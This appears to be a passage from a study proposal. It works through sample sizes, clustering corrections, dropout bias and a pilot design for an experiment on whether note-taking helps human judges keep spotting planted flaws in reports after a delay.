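Twelve groups of 1,090 judgements make 13,080 in total. At half an hour each and 18 dollars an hour, the rate Liu and colleagues paid, they would cost about 118,000 dollars, not counting pay for time spent waiting. Pooling the groups to compare all judgements with notes against all those without gives 6,540 on each side, enough to detect a difference of about two points. Testing whether notes remove a five-point fall would take about twice as many judgements per group, because it means comparing two differences.

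These figures treat every judgement as independent, but a careful person will be careful on every report. If each person makes m judgements in the same group, and the correlation between them is ρ, the researchers must multiply the total by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each person makes eight judgements and the correlation between them is 0.05, the required sample grows by a factor of 1.35, so each group needs about 1,470 judgements from 184 people. Giving each person waits of different lengths would reduce this number, since the researchers could compare the same person's judgements across waits. Each person should still either write notes throughout or not at all, because someone who has learned to write them may keep doing so mentally. The trial also needs many different reports. Success in the study of hidden programming mistakes varied enormously between tasks, so a handful of reports could easily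 give a misleading average.

Some people in the day-long groups won't come back, and they may not be typical. Suppose the whole group would have averaged 80 per cent accuracy, but the tenth who stay away would have averaged 60. Those who return will then average about 82, which would hide almost half of a five-point fall in accuracy. The researchers should therefore report how many people didn't return, and calculate how much different assumptions about them would change the result.

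A pilot could first test whether people still remember their doubts after the wait. Participants would return, read the reply and list every reason they could think of to reject the report. If the share who mention the planted flaw fell from 80 to 60 per cent, about 80 people per group would be enough to detect the drop. There would be four groups, with no wait or a day's wait and with or without notes, so the pilot would need roughly 320 people making one judgement each.
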